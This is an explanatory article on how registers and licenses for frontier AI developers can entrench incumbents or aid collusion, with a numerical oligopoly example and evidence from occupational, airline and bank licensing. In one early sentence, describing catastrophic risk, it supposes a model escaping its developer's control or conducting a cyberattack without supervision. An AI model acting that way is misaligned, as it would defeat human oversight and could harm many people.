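# Registration and licensing of AI developers: how they can create cartels of incumbents, and how to design them so they do not

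## What AI developer registers, licenses and licensing bodies are

An AI developer register is an official list that companies building advanced AI models must join by filing information about themselves. An AI developer license is permission that such a company must obtain before it trains or releases a model. Since 2023, legislators and several of these companies have proposed one or the other. Most of the proposals concern frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A few laws already require these firms to file information with a public authority, but no US state or EU law requires a license to train a model.

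The case for such schemes rests on the risk of rare but very large accidents and misuse. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most prominent bill on the subject in Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Someone might use the model to build a weapon, the model might carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or it might escape its developer's control. To prevent such incidents, an authority needs to know who is training these models, and may want the power to stop them.

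The case against licensing is mostly about competition. Whoever decides which companies may build advanced AI also decides who may compete with the companies already building it, and some of those companies were among the first to ask for licensing.

### Who can say no, and when

Politicians and companies use the words "register", "license" and "certification" loosely, sometimes for the same scheme. The three differ in who can say no to the developer and when.

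The authority that keeps a register must list any developer that fills in the form properly. With a company register, for example, the founders submit a name, an address and a list of directors, and if the filing is complete, the registrar must enter the company, whatever the merits of its business plan. The authority can still fine a firm that doesn't register, and an AI register also gives it a person to call when a model does something alarming.

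A licensing requirement lets an authority refuse permission before an activity starts. A state tests new drivers before letting them drive alone, and it can fail them. It can also attach conditions, such as wearing glasses, and revoke a license after a drunk-driving conviction. An AI licensing body could likewise refuse a company a license, attach conditions to it, or later revoke it.

Under certification, the activity is legal with or without a certificate. A farmer without an organic certificate may sell the same carrots, but not as organic. In practice, certification can have an effect similar to licensing. If insurers or government buyers will deal only with certified AI developers, a company without the certificate may be free to train models but unable to sell them.

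Official names don't reliably show whether a scheme is a register, a certification or a license. Many electrical products carry a seal that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calls a certification, but it works as a license for the product because manufacturers may not sell most radio-emitting products without the FCC's authorization. China's "filing" system for generative-AI services offered to the public sounds like a register, but it also works as a license because a provider must pass a security assessment before launch and the regulator can hold the service back.

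The licensing body is the organization that can refuse or revoke a license. It is usually a government agency, but the state can also delegate the job to an incorporated body, such as a bar association. In many US states, lawyers must belong to the state bar to practice, and the state's highest court oversees the bar. Because lawyers' dues fund the bar, it resembles a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, usually under a government agency. In AI policy, the standard model of an SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

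A self-regulatory organization (SRO) works as a licensing body when the law requires membership to do business. Federal law generally requires a broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion ends the business. If AI companies set up a standards body that no law requires them to join, a developer it expels can go on training models.

Governments can also restrict an AI system later without requiring its developer to get approval first. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a reported incident. The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders. A newcomer would need no approval to start under either bill, whereas a licensing system would make it wait for a license first.

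### What the license attaches to

A government that licenses AI must choose what to license, and that choice affects how often a developer needs approval.

A government could license people, as it does doctors, and require engineers to qualify before they work on frontier models. None of the main AI schemes does this. A government could also license the firm, much as a bank needs a charter. One approval then covers whatever the company does afterwards, so a new entrant pays to apply only once, but it pays at the start, when it has the least money and no track record. A model license is more like drug approval, because the company must return to the regulator with each new product. That burdens a company that releases ten models a year more than one that releases two, regardless of which is older.

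Licensing the training run is the most awkward of these. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and nobody knows for certain what a model can do until training ends. A regulator deciding beforehand has to rely on a proxy, usually a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Regulators use compute because a developer can estimate it in advance. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models, though it does not license training runs.

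The last candidate for licensing is the assessor, the outside organization that checks a developer's safety work. Under the FRONTIER Act, organizations that assess the largest developers would need a license that the government could refuse or revoke. Large developers themselves would have to file a statement and pay a fee. Although the bill forbids unregistered firms to operate, this is a register rather than a license, because the official who receives the statement would have no ground for rejecting a complete one.

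### Incumbents, entrenchment, cartels and capture

An incumbent is a firm already established in the market when a rule takes effect. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that the rule gives incumbents over actual or potential rivals. A requirement that no new firm can meet for a decade would count as entrenchment, but a few weeks' head start for companies that already employ compliance lawyers hardly would.

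A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit output, prices, quality or entry instead of competing. People often use the word for the feared result of licensing, but licensing can entrench incumbents without any agreement between them. If a license costs more than a fourth company can afford, it protects the three incumbents even if their executives have never met. Entrenchment and cartels can occur together, since firms that sit on the same licensing body have more occasions to make agreements, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

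Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated firms rather than the public because those firms designed or influenced it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, describes it in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC administers more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcast licenses were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices as well as prevent interference, but he says the industry got those expectations weakened or removed over the years. He calls a license first of all "an act of exclusion". His account is one former official's judgment of one industry, and airwaves are scarce in a way that software is not. Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so some broadcasters had to be excluded regardless of politics.

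For AI, then, the question to ask of any scheme is whether the gate itself reduces competition, and by how much. The word "itself" is there because frontier AI would be a concentrated business with no regulation at all. Training a leading model takes enormous sums, scarce chips and scarce people. Suppose that six firms would be training frontier models in some future year if there were no license, and that with a license there are four. The gate has then cost two competitors. If there would have been four anyway, it has cost none, and a critic who points at four license holders and says "cartel" has proved nothing about the license. (Counting firms is crude. A gate can leave the number unchanged and still let prices rise, or delay a challenger by a year.)

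Some loss of competition may also be intended. Licensing is supposed to exclude developers with reckless security, even though this removes competitors. The harder cases are those in which it excludes or deters a firm that would have been as safe as the licensed ones.

### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

Licensing became a prominent idea in American AI policy on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Lindsey Graham noted that building a nuclear power plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its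 license. Christina Montgomery of IBM did not think a new agency was needed and said only that some tools should "potentially" be licensed.

Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Altman proposed to Senator John Kennedy an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He did not say whether an "effort" is a company, a model or a training run. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, without choosing between the two.

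The first legislative blueprint has the same ambiguity. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced it on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). In AGORA's copy, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), the heading of the first item calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, but the sentence beneath it requires companies only to "register". The details suggest a real license, because registration would have been conditional on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and such conditions have no force unless someone can refuse applicants who fail them. The senators also anticipated the risk of capture and wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Congress did not enact the framework.

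In his February 2024 essay, Wheeler called a license for the biggest developers a "golden ticket", an objection that has persisted since. He added that people can use and modify models that anyone can download and run, now usually called open-weight models, without asking permission, as pirate radio stations use the airwaves, so a license for the few largest companies would leave much of the technology untouched.

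By 2026 the main American proposals went less far than Altman's. The FRONTIER Act pairs its register with licensed assessors. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29 does not require anyone to hold a license. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting companies choose their own auditors instead of requiring government-licensed ones.

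The industry has meanwhile returned to the FINRA model, but without the government. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch around the turn of the year, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted a federal overseer (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

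### Where the schemes stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and its text is still changing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with two co-sponsors from each party. The House referred it that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

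Trahan is now rewriting the bill. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws it targeted. On November 19 she released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

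Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act will almost certainly need a new number. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for frontier-safety legislation but says its scope and timing are uncertain under a Republican president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Readers who find H.R. 9925 cited in 2027 may need to check which version is meant.

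Of the seven schemes below, only China's makes a developer wait for a government's approval before it launches a product.

| Scheme | Instrument | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission from developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Law; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports; no register or license | Law; in force since January 2026 |
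| New York RAISE Act | Register, with a published safety framework and incident reports | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| China's generative-AI filing | A license in practice, for services offered to the public | In force since August 2023 |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Register for large developers; license for assessors | Introduced July 23, 2026; no floor vote; sponsor rewriting it |
| US voluntary testing framework | Voluntary government access to models before release | June 2026 executive order called for it; terms not public as of early November |
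| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Industry-run standards body with no government overseer | Planned; launch hoped for by early 2027 |

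## How licensing can shut out rivals and help firms collude

Licensing can raise established firms' profits by keeping rivals out or by making it easier for those firms to stop competing with one another. Either effect can occur without anyone intending it, but economists have long had an explanation for why firms might seek such rules deliberately.

### Why an industry would ask for a license

The University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that an industry would prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while the profits from limiting entry stay with existing firms. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

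Voters put up with this, in his account, because it costs each of them little. A household has little reason to spend an evening studying a rule that costs it a few dollars a year, while the firms that profit from the rule will pay for lobbying and campaigns.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the argument to AI safety rules and adds Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists support a ban on alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support it because they profit from it. On this view, AI safety advocates may be sincere and established developers may share their worries, but the resulting rules can still cost smaller rivals more.

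Stigler's claim is too strong as he stated it. A critic writing in ProMarket says that he "overclaims", and his own tests gave mixed results. He checked whether states licensed 11 occupations earlier where those occupations were larger or more concentrated in cities, and fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant. His figures on oil import quotas even show that the political process favored small firms. The smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, in which a rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms because they can more easily bear its costs. The milder version is the better one to apply to AI licensing. A license that helps incumbents may still be worth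 having, so its safety benefits and its effects on competition need to be examined separately.

### How a license keeps a rival out

The most obvious way licensing can shut out rivals is by imposing fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a firm sells. A security audit costs a developer with no customers nearly as much as it costs one with ten million.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why incumbents might not oppose a cost that they must pay too. The paper compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up. Predatory pricing is expensive, and the predator may never recover the money. Raising a rival's costs works at once, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less and cannot cut prices as far. The tactic is profitable when it raises the price the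 dominant firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises that firm's own average cost.

Their example of a way to do this was a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. An AI license could work like this if it required the tests, documents and security arrangements that the leading company already uses. The leader could comply without changing anything. A newcomer with a different method, perhaps a better one, would have to adopt the leader's method as well or persuade the licensing body to accept its own.

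Stigler found an obvious case of rules protecting incumbents in the truck regulations of the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A standard for AI developers would rarely favor incumbents so openly. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, counts expertise in AI safety and governance among the assets that early leaders build up as they succeed. A license that demands this expertise therefore favors firms that started early. It may also favor careful firms, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much it does of each.

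Licensing delays can shut out firms that could afford the fee. While a startup waits for approval, it has to pay its engineers and rent chips, but it earns nothing from the model it cannot release. An incumbent waiting for approval of a new model can still earn money from its existing ones.

Refusal is the strongest barrier, since a newcomer with rich investors can pay a fee or wait out a delay but cannot use its money to get past a refusal. Some cities cap the number of taxicabs, and *Economics of Occupational Licensing* describes the cost of a license under such a cap as "implicitly infinite". Even if the law sets no cap, an authority that may refuse any applicant it considers unnecessary can impose one case by case. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in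 1938.

### A worked example: four firms and a license

How much a license cost matters depends on how close the weakest firm already is to leaving. A standard textbook model makes this exact.

Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce without knowing what the others will choose. If total output is *Q*, the price is P = a − bQ, so the price falls as the firms produce more. Each unit costs *c* to make. A firm producing *q* units earns (a − bQ − c) × q before fixed costs. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when its margin, P − c, equals b × q. Since the firms are identical, Q = Nq, and solving for *q* gives

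q = (a − c) / (b(N + 1)).

The margin is then (a − c) / (N + 1), and multiplying it by *q* gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

(a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²).

Now let a − c = 100 and b = 1, and let each firm have a fixed cost of 350 a year. With four firms, each earns 10,000 / 25 = 400, which leaves 50 after the fixed cost. A fifth firm would cut each firm's earnings to 278, less than the fixed cost, so it stays out.

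The government then introduces a license with an annual cost. The table shows the outcome for several costs. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Annual cost of the license | Firms that survive | Margin on each unit | Net profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 50 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 3 | 25 | 175 | 2,813 |
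| 300 | 2 | 33 | 461 | 2,222 |
| 800 | 1 | 50 | 1,350 | 1,250 |

A license costing 40 leaves all four firms in the market but cuts each firm's profit from 50 to 10, so all four should lobby against it. A license costing 100 raises each firm's fixed costs to 450, above the 400 that each of four firms can earn. One leaves, and the other three then earn 625 each before fixed costs. Even after paying for the license, each makes a profit of 175, more than three times what it made before.

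Any license cost between 50 and 225 a year would remove one firm and make the rest better off. The firms could all favor the license without knowing which of them would leave. If each had a one-in-four chance of leaving, its expected profit would be about 131, compared with 50 without a license.

Hviid and Olczak (2015) proved a general version of this result in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, and they give regulation as one example of how a firm could raise everyone's fixed costs. The strategy is profitable if losing a competitor raises each remaining firm's profit more than adding one would lower it, which holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms. It can be profitable even if the firm's own costs rise more than its rivals'. A firm that could choose the size of the cost would keep raising it until no rivals were left.

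Someone drafting a license needs to know the profit of the weakest firm worth keeping, which is 50 here. Without that number, they can't tell much about how an estimated compliance cost of 40 or 100 would affect competition.

The fourth firm's departure costs buyers 387.5 a year, while the firms together gain 325 after license costs. If the license cost consists of real work, such as audits and paperwork, society loses 62.5. If it is simply a fee paid to the treasury, the government also collects 300 from the three remaining firms, and society gains 237.5.

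Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explained this odd result. The fourth firm sells 20 units, but its entry raises total output only from 75 to 80, because it takes most of its customers from the other three. It also spends 350 duplicating their fixed costs. Mankiw and Whinston noted that a licensing fee could leave society better off in a market like this one. They also showed that the result can reverse when products differ, because a new firm then gives buyers a variety they did not have before and can't capture its full value in the price. AI models do differ, and a fourth developer might bring an idea the other three lack, so the fee argument is a weak basis for restricting entry to AI development.

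### How a license helps the survivors collude

The three remaining firms could earn even more by agreeing to produce less. If they jointly behaved like a monopolist, they would make 50 units in total instead of 75, and each would earn 833 before fixed costs instead of 625. But each would then have a reason to cheat, because a firm that doubled its output while the other two kept to the agreement would earn 1,111.

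Whether cheating pays depends on what follows. Suppose the other firms respond by competing normally forever after. The cheater gains 278 once and loses 208 in every later period. Economists weigh the two with a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. If next period's dollar is worth 57 cents or more, cheating doesn't pay and the agreement holds without a contract. In general the least discount factor that sustains full collusion in this model is

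(N + 1)² / (N² + 6N + 1).

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion, a measure of how patient firms must be, is 0.57 with three firms and 0.61 with four. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application* (2012), a course chapter on implicit cartels, explains that in the same model it rises toward 1 as firms are added, so with very many firms almost no amount of patience is enough.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.57 is real but small. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values next year's dollar at 91 cents, well above both thresholds. A period in the model is however long a firm can cheat before the others notice and respond. At that discount rate, four firms could sustain collusion if they noticed and responded to cheating within about 5.2 years, and three firms could if they did so within about 5.9. Losing one competitor therefore does little by itself, but licensing could matter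 more by changing how easily firms catch a cheater and how severely they can punish it.

An earlier paper by Stigler, *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), treats collusion as a policing problem in which firms must detect secret price cuts. A member that secretly undercuts the agreed price will earn more than one that conforms. Its rivals usually can't see its prices, so they have to judge from their own lost customers whether someone is cheating or they are just unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 may shrug off losing 20, but one who loses 400 in 1,000, the same proportion, will conclude that the die is unfair.

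The more customers a firm gives a secret discount to, the more likely its rivals are to find out. Stigler calculated that if each discount had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, a firm that gave it to 100 customers would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, and a firm that gave it to 1,000 would almost certainly be caught. Collusion should therefore hold best on prices for small customers, who are numerous, and break down on prices for large ones. AI companies would then find it easier to collude on published subscription prices than on a contract negotiated privately with a bank.

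When colluding firms share information, secret discounts become much harder to hide. In one of Stigler's cases, ten firms sell to 100 customers, nine in ten of whom normally stay with their supplier. One firm could raise its sales by about 50 percent through such discounts before any single rival grew suspicious. If the other nine pooled their records, the limit would fall to 29 percent. Stigler also thought collusion would work best against buyers who report exactly what they pay, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

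A licensing body could provide this kind of information by accident. If developers had to file their prices, planned training runs or release dates, and competitors could read the filings, any agreement on those matters would be easier to police. The public has good reasons to want some of the same information, so it is probably better to limit who sees commercial details, and when, than to stop collecting them.

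Licensing conditions could also make it easier for firms to reach an agreement in the first place. Stigler thought firms could collude on things other than price if they could identify a policy that suited them all. He put "favorable legislation" among the easy cases and "directions of research" among the hard ones. Competing laboratories would find it difficult to agree on how ambitious to be. They could much more easily agree to test each new model for six months, particularly if a licensing standard already sets that period. Six months of testing might be good policy, but it also means no firm has to worry about a rival releasing earlier.

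Licensing can also make the punishment for cheating harsher. In the example, a firm caught cheating goes back to normal competition and still earns 175 a year. If its rivals could get its license revoked, it would earn nothing. The lowest discount factor that sustains collusion would then fall from 0.57 to 0.42, a much larger drop than the fourth firm's departure caused.

The threat of losing a license can enforce collusion only if competitors influence revocation. An independent agency is unlikely to expel a firm for selling too cheaply, but a board run by the firm's competitors might find a pretext. According to Econlib, an online economics library, professional licensing boards discipline their members more readily for breaking rules that limit competition than for harming consumers. Those boards oversee thousands of practitioners. A board overseeing three or four AI companies would face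 more scrutiny over each expulsion, and much more money would be at stake.

Even a well-policed cartel attracts newcomers with its high profits. Suppose the firms in the example colluded perfectly and admitted every entrant to the cartel on equal terms. Without a license, firms would keep entering until seven shared the monopoly profit and fixed costs used up nearly all of it. With a license costing 100, there would still be room for five. A fee therefore gives a cartel little protection, because collusion raises the amount newcomers are willing to pay to enter. A cartel is much better protected when the licensing authority can refuse applicants at its discretion.

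### What the example leaves out

The example assumes identical firms, so it omits the loss that occurs when a license keeps out a firm with a better product or lower costs. That loss could be far larger than the 62.5 a year calculated above, and buyers would not notice it because the better product would not exist.

It also holds the market's size constant. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) found that in a growing market, the prospect of a new entrant can completely undermine collusion among incumbents, even when the firms could collude successfully after the newcomer arrived. Demand for AI has grown quickly, which makes a lasting cartel less likely as long as entry stays open. By the same reasoning, a license that closed off entry would remove one of the main obstacles to a cartel.

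The model also leaves out developers outside the licensing scheme. If customers can switch to a foreign service or an open-weight model, three licensed firms cannot charge much more than those alternatives are worth. The model assumes that firms leave as soon as they lose money, but a young AI company may lose money for years while its investors wait. A license affects such a company by changing its investors' estimate of what it will eventually earn.

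The example also leaves out the law. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output, and fear of prosecution deters agreements that would hold under the example's arithmetic. Firms that reach the same result without communicating are much harder to prosecute.

### The case for licensing, in the same terms

Licensing also has benefits, which come from addressing problems that competition doesn't solve. The oldest argument of this kind concerns quality that buyers cannot see. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only an average price, so the owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

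Hayne Leland (1979) showed that this deterioration is a general problem in markets with hidden quality, and that a minimum standard can leave society better off by removing the worst sellers. Carl Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, studied a standard that forces professionals to invest in their training. Licensing helps nobody and harms some if customers can observe that investment. If they can't, it may raise total surplus, but it tends to help customers who value quality highly at the expense of those who would have chosen something cheaper.

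Shapiro's argument about hidden investments applies in part to AI. A company that buys access to a model can test whether it writes good code, but can't easily check how well the developer protects the model from theft or how hard anyone looked for dangerous abilities before release.

However, hidden quality alone is a weak reason to exclude anyone. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected Leland's conclusion that licensing would always be desirable under certain cost conditions. He found that a minimum standard may or may not help. Certification might solve the problem without keeping any firm out. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better, although Shapiro warns that firms may then overspend to impress customers. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that better perceived quality offset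 80 percent of the price increases caused by occupational licensing in US states, but that licensing still caused a net loss.

The stronger argument for licensing concerns harm to people who never bought the product. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Certificates don't help much, because a customer could believe one and still choose the cheaper model. Someone has to require the precaution or make the developer pay for the damage afterwards, and a developer can't pay more than it owns.

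The example shows how large that danger must be to justify losing the fourth firm. Suppose each developer imposes expected harm worth *h* a year on outsiders, and the license reduces this by a share *s* for each remaining developer. Total expected harm falls from 4h to 3(1 − s)h, a saving of (1 + 3s)h. The license is worth having if this saving exceeds the 62.5 lost in the market. If the license halves the risk, *h* must exceed 25. It would if each developer had more than a 1 in 400 chance each year of causing damage worth 10,000, which is about three years of the market's total value to buyers and sellers.

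If the license does nothing for safety, so that *s* = 0, its only benefit is having one fewer developer, and *h* must exceed 62.5 for the license to be worthwhile. This threshold favors the license because it assumes that the danger depends on the number of developers. If the danger depends instead on how much people use AI, losing the fourth firm reduces it only slightly, since the other three expand and total output falls only from 80 to 75. The case for the license then depends almost entirely on *s*, the share of the danger it removes from the firms that stay.

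Licensing is therefore worth the lost entry when the possible harm to outsiders is large and the licensing body can tell careful developers from careless ones. It must also do better than less restrictive alternatives. If a register or the threat of lawsuits would achieve most of the same reduction in risk and keep the fourth firm in business, only the additional safety from licensing counts in its favor. Frontier AI more easily meets the condition of large potential harm. It is much less certain that an examiner can reliably measure how careful a developer is.

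Leland found that a profession or industry that chooses its own minimum quality standard will probably set it too high, because a higher standard means fewer competitors. His warning would apply to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning if a law required developers to join it. Outsiders would struggle to spot an excessive standard, because it would look like the industry was taking safety seriously.

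## What licensing did to competition in other industries

Economists can measure how licensing affects competition and quality in industries that governments have licensed for decades, but none of those industries closely resembles frontier AI. Applying the findings to AI therefore requires knowing what each study compared, and whether the excluded firms could not afford a license, could not wait for one or could not get one.

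### Occupations

The best data come from occupational licensing, because American states differ in which jobs require a license. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) used a specially designed national survey in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*. They found that 29 percent of employees held a government license and that licensing was associated with about 18 percent higher wages. In an earlier draft, they estimated the gap at about 14 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on method. Government certification had a much smaller effect on pay.

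This contrast suggests that the extra pay comes more from keeping people out than from the reassurance a credential gives customers. It isn't proof, because people who complete a demanding course may be more able or determined, and might have earned more anyway. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, summarizing their study of licensed workers, left open whether the gains came from restricted supply or from a reputation that customers value.

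Kleiner and Soltas dealt with part of this problem by comparing places instead of individuals. For example, 21 states license dispensing opticians, who supply prescription glasses, and 29 do not. Kleiner and Soltas checked whether opticians in states with more licensing differed from opticians elsewhere by more than other workers in those states differed from workers in the same jobs elsewhere. They did this for hundreds of occupations at once, using the US government's monthly labor survey.

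Moving an occupation from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by about 15 percent and cut employment by about 25 percent (29 log points). It also delayed workers' entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years. The main barriers were cost and delay, since a state will normally license anyone who finishes the training and passes the exam.

The surviving firms in the four-firm example gained from the license, but Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensed workers lost. In their estimates, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value that an occupation creates for workers and customers together. Workers bore 70 percent of that loss, because higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Workers already in the job when the law takes effect are the most likely to gain, if it exempts them from the training. A clause exempting existing developers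 from a new AI license would benefit them in the same way.

Licensing looks much better in occupations that nearly every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas calculated that a license raises what customers will pay by 50 percent in an occupation that every state licenses, enough to make society better off, and not at all in an occupation that no state licenses. They extrapolated both figures beyond their data, because states can't be compared when they all have the same rule. The pattern is still plausible, since customers have more reason to value a license for a doctor than for a cashier.

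The results have other weaknesses. Only 83 percent of registered nurses in the survey said they held a license, although every state requires one. Errors like this probably inflate the estimates modestly. Kleiner and Soltas also admit that they don't fully know why states license different jobs. More importantly for AI, they assume that bad work harms only the customer who paid for it. They note that a license may be worth more than their method can detect in construction, where a mistake can injure a passerby. The main argument for licensing AI developers also concerns harm to people other than the customer.

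### Airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board had far more discretion than an occupational licensing board. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had refused to admit any new trunk airline (one that flew the main long-distance routes), and it kept refusing until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Eleven trunk airlines were still in business in the 1970s. The Board did admit a group of smaller "local service" airlines, but their number fell from 19 to ten or fewer, and they carried only about 10 percent of domestic passengers. It also kept existing airlines off one another's routes. For several years it didn't respond to their route applications, although the law required it to act as speedily as possible.

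The best evidence of what this cost passengers comes from California. An airline that flew only within one state did not need the Board's permission, and several such airlines flew between California's cities. The economists Michael Levine, in 1965, and William Jordan, in 1970, found that these airlines did well with very little regulation. They filled more of their seats than the airlines the Board had approved and charged about half as much.

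The difference isn't all due to the limits on entry. The Board also controlled fares, so an approved airline could not have matched the California prices. California's airlines also had busy routes and good weather, and did not have to serve small towns. But both groups flew similar aircraft in the same years, so comparing them is better than comparing fares before and after 1978. Fares had been falling for decades before deregulation, as faster and larger planes came into service.

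The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, tried a more systematic comparison. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* (1977) updated and extended Theodore Keeler's study of regulated fares and found that airlines could carry passengers at lower cost. Richard Caves had already found, in 1962, no evidence that larger airline networks had lower costs. If he was right, the industry had room for more airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board was keeping them out.

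After deregulation, new airlines entered quickly. People Express, which began flying in 1981, became famous for low fares and crowded planes, but by 1986 it had run out of money and a rival bought it. Many other newcomers also failed or merged, as did several of the old trunk airlines. By the mid-2010s, four companies carried about four-fifths of domestic passengers. Removing the license let in competitors and lowered fares, but the number of airlines did not stay high. Some of the concentration that critics blamed on the Board would probably have happened without it.

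### Banks

Banking shows how easily people can blame licensing for the effects of a bad economy. Opening a bank in the United States requires a charter from a state or federal authority. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, new banks used to peak at around 2.5 percent of all banks in each business cycle. That pattern ended with the 2007–09 recession. Over 2,000 new banks opened from 1990 to 2008 and only seven from 2009 to 2013, according to an abstract reproduced by the research blog beSpacific.

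Many in the industry blamed regulation, including the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and new rules from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In 2009 the FDIC extended its period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven. But interest rates had also fallen close to zero, which narrows the gap between what banks earn on loans and what they pay depositors.

The number of new banks fell from over 130 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to less than one a year after it. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2016) used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how economic conditions affect decisions to open a bank, then predicted how many would have opened after the crisis under the old rules. They found that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, so keeping the old rules would have added at most about 32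 new banks a year.

The new rules could still have kept banks from opening in better times. Suppose a founder will open a bank only if it should earn $1 million a year, and expects $1.2 million. The weak economy cuts the expected profit to $700,000. The new rules alone would have cut it to $800,000. Either change would stop this founder, but Adams and Gramlich would count the bank among the 75 percent, because it would not have opened even under the old rules. They say that the separate effect of regulation is harder to measure.

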